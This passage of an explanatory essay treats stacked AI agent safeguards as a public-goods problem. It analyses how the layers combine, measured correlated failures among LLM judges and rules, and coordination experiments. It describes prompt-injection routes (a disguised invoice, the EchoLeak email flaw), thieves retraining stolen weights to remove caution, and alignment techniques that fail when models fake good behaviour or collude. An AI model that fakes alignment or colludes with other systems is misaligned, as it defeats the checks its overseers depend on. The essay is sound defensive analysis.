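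That range depends on how harm spreads. A bomb explodes on only one plane, but a virus that enters a network through one unprotected computer can damage all the others. With the same probabilities and ten parties, an airline acting alone would still pay up to 180.9 for protection, while a computer owner acting alone would pay only up to 77.5. The computer owner's limit approaches zero as the network grows. The expense agent's suppliers are more like the computer owners, because a breach at one can hurt the other three at the same time. For four suppliers with these figures, the limit would be about 146, so each would wait for the others if protection cost between about 146 and 200.

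Some shared dangers work differently. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a person has less reason to get vaccinated when everyone else already has, and that a visible burglar alarm may send the thief to a neighbour's house. A later paper, *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003), extends the analysis to parties that differ from one another and gives conditions under which a change by some parties leads the rest to change too.

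### Following each route

Most AI systems combine these structures, because harm can take several routes and each route crosses its own set of layers. If the layers on a route fail independently, their efforts add up. If harm takes whichever route is least protected, the safety of the system is the smallest of these totals:

S = the minimum, over all routes r, of the sum of xᵢ for the layers i on route r

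The summation rule fits if every route crosses every layer. The weakest-link rule fits if each route crosses only one layer and every layer is on at least one route. If the layers on a route all miss the same cases, the highest effort among them counts instead of the sum of their efforts.

The disguised invoice passes through all four layers. An intruder who breaks into the host's servers and copies the stored emails passes through only the hosting layer. The theft doesn't involve the model or any tools, and the operator monitoring the agent's actions sees nothing because the agent hasn't done anything.

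| | Miss rate, invoice route | Miss rate, server route | Worst route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original efforts | 1.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Training's misses halved | 0.75% | 50% | 50% |
| Hosting's misses halved | 0.75% | 25% | 25% |

With only these two routes, the host alone determines S. The invoice route includes hosting and three other layers, so it can never be the less protected of the two. This would be true even if the host made more effort than anyone else. The name "weakest link" is therefore misleading here, because the host determines S by being the only layer on the other route.

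Suppose there is a third route, in which an employee with a valid account orders an improper payment. The model can't tell it from a proper one and the host sees ordinary traffic, so only the tool builder's spending limits and the monitoring operator can stop it. Together they miss 40 percent of 25 percent, or 10 percent, of these payments. While hosting misses more than 10 percent, improving the tools doesn't improve S. Once hosting misses less than 10 percent, the payment route becomes the worst one, and the tool builder and the monitoring operator can each free ride on the other. So the same four companies can face a weakest-link problem at one level of safety and a summation problem at another.

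A safeguard helps only against attacks that pass through it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since repaired, that meant a specially written email could expose data without any action by the user. The user's caution therefore added no protection against that attack.

The formula uses the minimum, which is exact if a single attempt takes the weakest route. If one attempt is made on each of the three routes, the system holds only if all three hold, which has a probability of 0.985 × 0.50 × 0.90, or 44 percent. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, calls this structure a "series system of parallel subsystems" and finds that, other things equal, a defender prefers it to the reverse arrangement of several complete chains in parallel. For example, if four parts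 each fail 20 percent of the time, two backed-up pairs in series work 92 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for two complete chains in parallel. A firm with money for extra protection should therefore generally back up each exposed point before it duplicates the whole system.

Hausken assumes that the parts fail independently. Where they don't, he suggests merging the dependent parts into one larger part until the remaining parts are roughly independent. For the expense agent, two layers that run on the same detection program would count as one.

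### Accidents and opponents

People who make honest mistakes and attackers who don't adapt aren't searching for the worst route, so the harm they cause depends on how often each route comes up. The expected number of harmful events is the number of attempts on each route multiplied by that route's miss rate, added up over all the routes.

Suppose the agent faces 1,000 attempts a month on the invoice route and four on the server route. At the original miss rates, 15 succeed on the invoice route and two on the server route. Halving training's misses prevents 7.5 of these successful attempts, and halving hosting's prevents 8.5. Work on training is now almost as valuable as work on hosting, although it does not improve S. An opponent who could choose the route would move all 1,000 attempts to the server route, where 500 would succeed.

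Hausken (2007) criticises much of the literature on security and reliability for treating the threat as fixed. In his model, an attacker and a single defender each decide how much to spend on every part. In a series system, the attacker can shift its spending to any part while the defender has to cover them all. In a parallel system, their positions are reversed. *Special versus general protection and attack of parallel and series components* (Hausken, 2017) likewise finds that the defender prefers the parallel system and the attacker prefers the series one.

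Some routes also take attackers more effort than others. Sending a thousand emails may be much easier than breaking into a single server, so attackers don't always prefer the route with the highest miss rate. In Varian's short model of one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up if its cost of effort, relative to what it stands to gain, is higher than the defender's. Otherwise the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking.

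An attacker may also choose among victims. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) describe a "weakest-target" game in *Secure or Insure?*, in which the attacker compromises only the least protected party and leaves the others unharmed. Each party then wants to be slightly better protected than the weakest, and for almost all the values they consider, the parties spend more in equilibrium than is best for the group. This could describe rival firms that each run an expense agent, but not the four suppliers of one agent, since a breach of the weakest supplier hurts them all.

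### Alarms, sandboxes and stolen models

Some safeguards, such as monitoring, are hard to place on a route, because an alarm can't stop an action by itself. Qi and colleagues list the anomaly monitor separately from the means of undoing an action and from the channels through which people receive alerts, approve actions or take over. These parts form a small series system inside the layer. Suppose the operator notices 90 percent of harmful actions but can halt the agent in time in only a third of those cases. The layer then stops 30 percent, and even a perfect detector would raise that to only 33 percent. If nobody has the authority to halt the agent, the layer stops nothing. The alarm may still help the companies repair the system before the next attack.

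A sandbox may limit the damage from an accident without making one less likely, for instance by letting the agent reach only one fifth of the mailbox. Grossklags and colleagues distinguish "self-protection", which lowers the probability of a loss, from "self-insurance", which lowers its size. In their model, the expected loss is the probability times the size. Cutting the damage to a fifth therefore reduces the expected loss as much as cutting the joint miss rate to a fifth, which would take 1.61 units of effort. For expected losses, a damage limit adds up with the other layers on every route it covers. It is worth less if the breach itself does the harm, as when a single leaked message is enough to ruin a negotiation.

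Their main example of self-insurance is a backup copy, which helps only the party that made it. The sandbox differs in that it reduces the loss for everyone, so it remains a public good. A company that can protect itself privately, through backups or otherwise, has less reason to pay for the shared protection.

Copied model weights are the most extreme case. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on other machines. The expense agent's tools, hosting and monitoring add up to 3.00 units of effort, but none of it counts once the weights are copied. Only training still protects the model, and it misses 30 percent of attempts. The thief can try as often as they like, and can also retrain the model to remove its caution. Effective protection has to come before the copying, from whoever stores the weights, and this is hosting work even if the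 model developer does it.

### Redundant protection or links in a chain?

People who work on AI safety describe layers both as backups for one another and as links in a chain, sometimes in the same document. In one post, Anthropic says it builds defences at several levels because no single one is enough, which is an argument for redundancy. It also warns that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a careless harness or tool, which treats the layers as links in a chain. It adds that a more open environment gives attackers more routes in, and that more tools let them do more damage once they are in.

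The redundancy view assumes that a harm must get past several layers, that the others keep working if one fails, and that they don't all miss the same cases. If so, even a mediocre safeguard is valuable, since one that misses half of what reaches it still halves the number of accidents. The view also assumes that nobody becomes less careful when a layer is added, which Cheng gives reason to doubt.

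The free-riding argument about AI safety usually depends on a similar picture. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn that countries, companies and research institutions may invest too little because they can benefit from others' investments. They add that a few powerful states might provide safety for everyone out of self-interest. Both ideas fit summation or best shot. In a chain, others' investments don't replace a party's own, and they usually make investing more worthwhile. Even a very powerful party can't make up for a gap elsewhere.

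The chain view assumes that harm can bypass the good layers, or that a failure in one layer disables the others. This view has a long history in computer security. Grossklags and colleagues call the weakest link the field's best-known public-goods problem, and explain that an attacker who breaks through an organisation's perimeter, perhaps because of one weak password, can often reach the rest of the network.

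The view is easy to apply too broadly, though. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "cross-layer cascade" for a failure that begins in one layer and spreads to others, such as a poisoned document that leads to a harmful action. The layers in such a cascade aren't necessarily links in a chain, as the weakest-link rule assumes. If the model, the tools and the monitoring operator each had a fair chance to stop the action, they were redundant layers that all failed. They were links in a chain only if the first failure disabled the later checks, as when an intruder in the host's servers can rewrite the records that the monitoring operator relies on.

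For the expense agent, the redundancy view fits the disguised invoice, and the chain view fits the break-in at the host.

### A practical test

A company can tell which rule applies by asking whether improving one layer still helps while another is poor. For example, if a good layer misses 10 percent and a poor one misses 50 percent, the company could look at the effect of halving each layer's misses in turn.

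| How harm gets through | Failures at first | Good layer improved | Poor layer improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must pass both layers, which fail independently | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| One failure is enough | 55% | 52.5% | 32.5% |
| It must pass both, and the poor layer misses everything the good one misses | 10% | 5% | 10% |

If improving the good layer barely helps, the stack is only as strong as its weakest layer, and the company should spend its money on the poor one. If it helps a great deal, the company should also try improving the poor layer. If that helps equally, improvements to the two layers add up. If it doesn't help at all, the poor layer catches only problems that the good one already catches, and the company could drop it or replace it with a different kind of check.

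The results hold only for the routes that the testers use. A team that sends only disguised invoices will find that all four layers add up, even if the host's servers are unprotected. Tests of protection against accidents should follow the routes that real incidents take, in realistic proportions. Tests of protection against an opponent must let the testers choose their own way in, including ways that never involve the model.

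## Do stacked safeguards fail independently?

The expense agent's four layers let through 1.5 percent of disguised invoices if the layers fail independently, but 25 percent if the other three catch nothing that monitoring misses. Researchers have measured where real checks fall between these two extremes, first with ordinary software and recently with safeguards for AI agents.

### Why separate checks make the same mistakes

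Two checks that were built separately and don't influence each other can still fail together, because the same cases can be hard for both. Suppose 90 percent of harmful actions are easy to recognise, and each check misses 5 percent of them. The other 10 percent are hard, and each check misses 55 percent of those. Each check then misses 10 percent of harmful actions overall. If their failures were independent, 1 percent of harmful actions would get past both. But about 30 percent of the hard cases get past both, which raises the joint miss rate to 3.25 percent.

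The general formula is

joint miss rate = (miss rate of A × miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the errors are independent, positive if the two checks tend to miss the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. In the example it is 2.25 percentage points.

Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI models that write software and AI models that check it. He argues that similar models have another source of shared errors, because one tends to overlook the flaws the other tends to produce. Buying the two models from different companies is weak evidence that they fail independently, since the companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes start from the same base model.

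### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such programs fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more.

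Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Based on their individual failure rates, that would have happened on about 127 tests if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

A second program can add little protection if it shares a mistake with the first. Some of the programs overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the program with 231 failures failed on all 37 of the other's tests. For this mistake, adding the worse program to the better one gave no extra protection, which is the best-shot pattern.

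Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. They had tested only one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents instead of students. From 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, they obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Voting still greatly reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts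 of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame in their experiment.

Voting helped less in a broader study. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and discarded the programs that failed a few basic tests. A single remaining program was completely correct 88 percent of the time on average, compared with 90 percent for a majority vote of three and 91 percent for a majority vote of five. These gains were 43 and 44 percent of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the gains were only 27 and 24 percent of what independent failures would have allowed. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request made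 much less difference than changing the model.

Even the most reliable pair of models reached only 97 percent, while the better of the two reached 98 percent alone. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs and found that failures which looked different often had the same cause. They did not test the largest models of the time, so the exact percentages may not hold for today's best systems.

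A majority vote among three members fails when two are wrong, while a stack of safeguards fails only when every safeguard misses the problem. The percentages therefore don't apply to safeguards, but safeguards may share errors in the same way.

### Do better models share more errors?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

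In a much smaller test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that four models from two companies all gave wrong answers to six of 46 questions. The models tended to be confident in these shared errors, so checking for low confidence scores would not have caught them.

These results apply only indirectly to safeguards that either stop an action or let it through. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, but two such safeguards that miss the same action always agree, because there is only one way to miss it. The more relevant measure is how often both err. Nogueira and colleagues also found the opposite tendency in code, where the stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures. It remains unclear whether replacing two weak judges with two strong ones makes their errors more or less independent.

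### Rules and judges for agent actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports the test closest to the expense agent's situation. In it, several checks each read an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. Yang calls each check a layer, although a single company, such as the tool builder, could run all of them.

The test used 1,119 actions labelled in advance, 560 of which a safe system should block. The first check is a set of 174 fixed rules, each of which looks for a pattern in the action's text. The other four checks are judges, which are language models that read the action and return a verdict. Three judges are Claude models from Anthropic and one is OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

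| Pair | Missed by each | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 59 (10.5%) and 59 (10.5%) | 6 (1.1%) | 29 (5.2%) |
| Rules and one judge | 75 (13.4%) and 59 (10.5%) | 8 (1.4%) | 7 (1.3%) |

Together, the two judges let through almost five times as many actions as they would if their failures were independent. The rules and the judge together let through very close to the number expected under independence, although the rules are less accurate than the judge they replace.

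To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang converts each result into "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would let through as much as the real stack, if each had the stack's typical miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' miss rates)

For two layers, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their miss rates. n is 2 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. If their miss rates differ, the minimum n is somewhat above 1.

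The two judges have a joint miss rate of 0.0518, and the geometric mean of their individual miss rates is 0.1054, so n = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32, equivalent to about one and a third independent layers. For the rules and the judge, the figures are 0.0125 and 0.1188, so n = −4.38 / −2.13 = 2.06, or about two independent layers. The excess over two could easily be due to chance.

The other pairs give similar results, but their exact values depend on how one scores escalations. Each check can escalate an action for human review, which neither permits nor stops it.

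| Pair | Escalation counts as caught | Escalation counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.21–1.57 | 1.22–1.44 |
| Rules and any one judge | 1.80–2.13 | 1.86–2.09 |

The choice of scoring matters most for GPT-5.5, which escalated 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate is 1.4 percent if escalations count as caught and 9.8 percent if they don't. The first figure is right only if somebody reads the escalations and decides well, and Yang has no data on human reviewers. Anthropic has observed that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests, which is a reason not to assume that reviewers will read each escalation carefully.

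Yang also tested a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of actions in the data. Pairing it with the other judges gives values between 1.26 and 1.43, similar to pairing two Claude models with each other. This supports Ghanem's warning about relying on different suppliers. Customers also may not know which model they are getting. Yang requested one version of Anthropic's Opus model throughout, but a different version answered in 50 of 112 batches, and usually the change was visible only in the log.

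### What another layer adds

Yang's figures show that comparing candidates' miss rates can mislead a company choosing a new safeguard. The table gives the number of actions, out of 560, that get past every check in a stack.

| Stack | Escalation counts as caught | Escalation counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude judges | 26 | 32 |
| The same, plus GPT-5.5 | 5 | 19 |
| The same, plus the rules instead | 4 | 4 |
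| All five | 2 | 2 |

On its own, GPT-5.5 is more accurate than the rules under either scoring. The difference is larger if escalations count as caught, with GPT-5.5 missing 1.4 percent and the rules 13.4 percent. But the rules are the better addition in both columns, by a wide margin if nobody handles the escalations.

An additional layer helps only with the cases the others let through. Those are a small share of all cases, so a layer's overall miss rate mostly reflects its performance on actions another layer would have stopped anyway.

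The same problem arises when a company improves a layer it already has. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, counting escalations as misses. But the larger rule set caught nothing that the original rules combined with any three judges had let through.

There was little left to catch, since only two to four actions had passed each of those stacks. The pairs provide better evidence. On the collection where the new rules made most of their catches, they removed about a third of the rule layer's misses. If the errors had stayed independent, the misses the rule layer shared with each judge should also have fallen by about a third. They did not fall for any of the four judges, because all four already caught every action the new rules caught there.

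By contrast, a list of 50 forbidden patterns, which misses 86 percent of harmful actions by itself, still caught two or three of the harmful actions that each group of three judges missed. The full rules catch many more. A good additional layer has to work differently from the existing ones and be competent at the kind of case they miss.

### How far the results carry

Yang found no significant correlation between the rules and any judge, while all six pairs of judges were significantly correlated. But this doesn't show that the rules and the judges fail independently. Yang set a standard for declaring two checks independent before collecting the final verdicts from the Claude judges, and no pairing of the rules with a judge met it. Each pair had only two to fourteen joint misses.

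This difficulty grows as safeguards improve, because a better stack has fewer joint failures to count. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when software must be extremely reliable.

The rules also had an advantage on most of the data. Their developers had tuned them on one of the three collections and added rules for cases they missed in another. The rules miss about 6 percent of the harmful actions in each of these two collections. They miss 52.9 percent in the third, which covers cloud systems and other areas outside the rules' original scope. Even if its errors are independent, a layer with that miss rate lets through about half of the harmful actions that the other layer misses.

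All three collections and the rules come from Yang's own project. On 558 risky commands collected by another team, every check missed more than half. The misses of rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence, though the judges' misses still overlapped more with one another than with those of the rules.

It is also unclear why the judges fail together. They may reason alike, or some actions may be hard for any judge. Yang estimated each action's difficulty from how many of the other checks missed it, and found that difficulty could explain between 31.8 and 61.8 percent of the excess joint misses. The figure depends on which checks are used to estimate difficulty and on how escalations are counted, so the data cannot separate the two explanations. Using a different kind of model could help if the judges reason alike, but would probably help much less if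 the actions are hard for any judge.

People or language models wrote the test actions, and no opponent adapted to the checks, so the rates measure performance on a fixed set of cases. A determined attacker could succeed more often. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) report in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that one safeguard let through 3 percent of attempts by one adapting opponent and 19 percent by another.

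### Safeguards within training

Yang's checks all examine an action after the model has proposed it. Developers also combine several techniques within the training layer, hoping that one will work where another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten techniques that each have a 10 percent chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10 percent if the techniques always fail together.

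Their analysis covers seven techniques:

- **Human feedback** trains the model on people's ratings of its answers.
- **AI feedback** uses another model's ratings, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training** has a less capable supervisor teach a more capable model.
- **Debate** has two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds and adjusts patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
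- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can solve, and then trains a stronger system on the results.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.

Dung and Mai then ask which techniques have a non-negligible chance of failing under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
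|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the technique's cost or loss of performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
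| Training on a narrow task makes the model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Lessons from training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

These entries follow the paper's summary table, leaving out those marked as unclear. Unlike the table, the paper's text also lists iterated amplification as vulnerable to faked good behaviour and collusion, and Scientist AI as vulnerable to extreme capabilities. One passage omits representation engineering from the last row.

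Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven conditions. They are also the easiest techniques to fit into current training, so a developer that combines the most convenient ones may get little extra protection. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, which makes them a promising pair in theory. But Dung and Mai know of no highly capable system trained through debate, and it is still unclear whether the two techniques would work together.

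The analysis is theoretical and, as Dung and Mai stress, exploratory. They did not measure failure rates, and two techniques vulnerable to the same condition need not fail on the same occasions. Counting shared conditions also gives each the same weight, although some may be much more likely than others. The first row is a different kind of problem, since a technique that developers refuse to pay for is never used and so cannot fail in use. The table is most useful as a list of combinations to test.

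### From summation towards best shot

If we convert Yang's miss rates into efforts as before, by taking minus the natural logarithm of each rate, we can see how close each pair's joint effort is to summation and to best shot.

| Pair | Efforts | Summation predicts | Best shot predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 2.25 and 2.25 | 4.50 | 2.25 | 2.96 |
| Rules and one judge | 2.01 and 2.25 | 4.26 | 2.25 | 4.38 |

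All of the rules' effort counts, but only 0.71 of the second judge's 2.25 units count. Similar checks therefore move a stack most of the way from summation to best shot, while checks that work differently can keep it close to summation.

This changes what each company is willing to pay. In the earlier example, the model developer valued a working system at $100,000 a month. Suppose one judge already protects the system, and the system's chance of failing equals that judge's miss rate. A second judge would cut that chance from 10.5 to 5.2 percent, so the developer would pay at most about $5,400 a month for it. Adding the rules instead would cut it to 1.3 percent and be worth up to about $9,300 a month, almost as much as a second judge would be worth if its errors were independent of the first's.

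If the tool builder and the monitoring operator could each supply only a judge, either would have much less reason to do so once the other had. The second judge would add little, so if one company held back, less safety would be lost than if the judges' benefits added up. If one company supplied rules instead, both checks would be worth having, and more safety would be lost if either company left the work to the other.

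But a stack can fit summation well and still gain nothing when one layer improves. Before Yang added the cloud rules, the rules and a judge together protected about as well as two independent layers. Under summation, cutting the rules' misses by a fifth should then have cut the joint misses by a fifth, but in the test the joint misses did not fall. The tool builder therefore can't work out the value of an improvement from its own test results. It would need to test the improvement on actions that the other companies' checks let through, and only those companies can supply them.

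## Why do groups settle on low effort when high effort would pay everyone more?

When only the lowest effort counts, a group can have many equilibria, and all its members may prefer the same one. Varian expects them to reach it. Since the 1980s, economists have tested this by paying people to play weakest-link games. Pairs often do reach it, but larger groups usually don't, even when nobody can gain by holding back.

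### The minimum-effort game

The best-known experiment is by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 people played the same game for ten rounds. In each round, every player privately chose a whole number from 1 to 7, representing effort, and earned this amount in dollars:

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

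Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7, but only $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns $0.10. Any of the seven numbers is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, because a player who alone goes higher loses 10 cents per step, and one who goes lower saves 10 cents per step but loses 20.

The players were identical, so they had no conflict of interest like the one between the expense agent's host and its model developer. Everyone would earn the most if all chose 7. But the players could not talk to each other, and after each round they learned only the group's lowest number.

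In *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2011), none of the seven groups reached the best outcome. The lowest number chosen in a group never exceeded 4 and never stayed above 1 for more than three rounds. In two groups, it was 1 in every round. By the end, more than three quarters of the players were choosing 1.

Van Huyck and colleagues also had some of the groups play a version in which effort was free, so earnings depended only on the lowest number. Choosing 7 then always paid at least as much as choosing a smaller number, and by the last round 96 percent of players chose it. When the experimenters restored the cost, effort collapsed again. The players had just seen one another succeed, but they hadn't needed to trust one another to do so.

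Pairs did much better, even with the cost in place. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber reports that when the same two people played together throughout, 12 of 14 pairs reached the outcome in which both choose 7. Players who got a new partner every round were less successful. Their choices showed no clear trend and settled very slowly, according to Crawford (1998) in *Traditional, Evolutionary, and Adaptive Approaches to Equilibrium Selection*.

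Weber also collected results from several experiments with similar games, all with effort levels from 1 to 7. The table shows the lowest effort in each group in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Between 2 and 6 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
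| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The steepest drop is between two players and three. The table has no groups of four, which is how many suppliers the expense agent has, but a group that size would fall between a size that usually misses the best outcome and a size that always does. In *Creating Expectational Assets in the Laboratory*, Knez and Camerer (1994) also merged pairs of groups, which always made the outcome worse.

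### How much confidence does high effort require?

Suppose a player has to choose between 7 and 1 and thinks that the others will also choose one or the other. Let p be the probability that all of them choose 7. Choosing 7 then pays $1.30 with probability p and $0.10 otherwise, while choosing 1 pays $0.70 whatever happens. Choosing 7 is at least as good if

1.30p + 0.10(1 − p) ≥ 0.70

which means that p must be at least one half. The figure is the cost of a unit of effort divided by the benefit of a unit of the minimum, 0.10/0.20, and it doesn't depend on the size of the group.

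The confidence a player needs in each of the others rises with the number of players. If m others choose independently, and each chooses 7 with probability q, the probability that all of them choose 7 is q^m. That probability must be at least one half, so q must be at least 0.5^(1/m).

| Other players | Confidence needed in each | Expected earnings from choosing 7 if q is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $1.18 |
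| 3 | 79% | $0.97 |
| 15 | 95% | $0.35 |

Someone who thinks each of the others is 90 percent likely to choose 7 should also choose 7 in a group of two or four. In a group of sixteen, the same person should choose 1 and take the certain $0.70. Even with that much confidence in each of the other fifteen, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one of them will choose less than 7.

The calculation assumes that players choose independently. If a player thinks the others will all reason alike and make the same choice, 50 percent confidence that they will choose high effort is enough to justify choosing it too, whatever the group's size. An announcement that everybody hears, or anything else that makes the players' expectations move together, could therefore help a large group far more than making each member slightly more reliable.

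Players can also choose a number in between. Each step up costs 10 cents and returns 20 cents if everyone else goes at least as high, so a player should choose the highest number that has at least a 50 percent chance of being matched or exceeded by all the others. Suppose each of the others is equally likely to choose 5, 6 or 7. A single partner has a two-thirds chance of choosing at least 6 and a one-third chance of choosing 7, so the best reply is 6. With three others, the chance that all of them choose 6 or higher is only about 30 percent, so the best reply is 5. Players in a group of four should therefore choose the bottom of the range they expect, and once they realise the others are doing the same, they should expect a lower range.

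Barbieri and Malueg's model has the same condition, except that its players are unsure of each other's costs. Here, everyone knows the costs and payoffs exactly, and doubt about the others' choices is enough to keep effort low.

### From a few low choices to a collapse

Strategic uncertainty explains why some players start below 7, but not why the whole group ends up at 1. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) explains the decline with a learning model in which players start with different guesses about what the others will do. After each round they move towards the latest minimum, but by different amounts, because each interprets the result a little differently.

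In a large group, these small differences push effort down. Suppose everyone has settled on 5, but in each round each player has a 10 percent chance of choosing 4. The minimum then has a 19 percent chance of falling to 4 in a pair and a 79 percent chance in a group of fifteen. Once it falls, the other players have reason to lower their own effort. A player who tries 6 instead doesn't change the minimum and loses 10 cents, so players stop trying higher effort.

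Crawford estimates from the experimental data that the differences between players disappear as they learn to predict one another. But by then the group has already drifted down to low effort, and it stays there. Players at 1 are now certain, correctly, that the others will also choose 1, so none of them has a reason to move alone, even though everyone would prefer 7.

Other experiments by Van Huyck and colleagues support this account. In these, nine players' earnings depended on the group's median choice instead of its minimum, so one low choice could do little damage. Crawford reports that in all twelve trials, the group's median stayed almost exactly where it was in the first round. In all nine large-group trials with the minimum, by contrast, effort drifted strongly down. The median groups did not usually reach the best outcome either, because they stayed so close to where they started.

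But Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why*, point out that the median games also had much steeper penalties for choices far from the group's, including negative earnings. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the penalties rather than from replacing the minimum with the median.

Pairs that stay together have a further advantage because one player can teach the other to choose a higher number. Someone who chooses 7 while their partner chooses 1 gives up 60 cents in that round. If the partner follows, each earns 60 cents more in every later round, so the first player recovers the loss in the first of those rounds. A player who will have a different partner in the next round has much less to gain from this. In a group of fifteen, the others don't notice one player choosing 7, because the announced minimum is still 1.

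Players seem to understand this from the start. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment by Clark and Sefton in which two players each chose between a safe option and a risky one that paid more if both chose it. In the first round, 60 percent of players who would keep the same partner took the risk, compared with 30 percent of those who would not.

### Which equilibrium should we expect?

Everyone choosing 7 and everyone choosing 1 are both Nash equilibria, so game theorists have proposed further principles for predicting which equilibrium the players will reach.

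**Payoff dominance** selects the equilibrium that everyone prefers, and Varian's expectation is based on this principle. It predicts an effort of 7 in both pairs and large groups, so the results from large groups contradict it.

**Security** means choosing the option with the best worst case. A player who chooses 1 is sure to earn $0.70, while any higher number could earn less. This fits what large groups do but wrongly predicts that pairs will also choose 1. Devetag and Ortmann object that security favours the safe choice however little it pays. Security also makes no prediction when effort is free, because every number then has the same worst case.

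**Risk dominance**, developed by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, compares how much a player loses by wrongly leaving each equilibrium. *An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) illustrates it with two players who each choose an effort of 1 or 2 and earn the lower effort minus c times their own. If both are at 1, a player who wrongly goes up to 2 loses c. If both are at 2, a player who wrongly drops to 1 loses 1 − c. The equilibrium with the larger loss is risk dominant, so high effort is risk dominant if c is less than one half. In the game that Van Huyck and colleagues used, a unit of effort costs exactly half of what a player earns from a unit of the minimum effort, so the comparison is a tie.

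Theorists disagree about how to extend risk dominance to larger groups and more choices. Anderson, Goeree and Holt proposed one way in 2001, which uses a **potential function**. This is a single function for the whole group, built so that when any one player changes effort, the function changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff. If a unit of the minimum is worth b to each of n players and a unit of effort costs c, the function is

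V = b × (lowest effort) − c × (sum of all efforts)

The sum includes everyone's costs, but the benefit appears only once. If everyone makes the same effort e, the function becomes V = e(b − nc). It is highest at the greatest possible effort if nc is less than b, and at the lowest possible effort if nc is more than b. High effort therefore requires

c/b < 1/n

The group gains from high effort whenever c is less than b, so this condition is much stricter than efficiency requires. With two players, the condition is the same as risk dominance.

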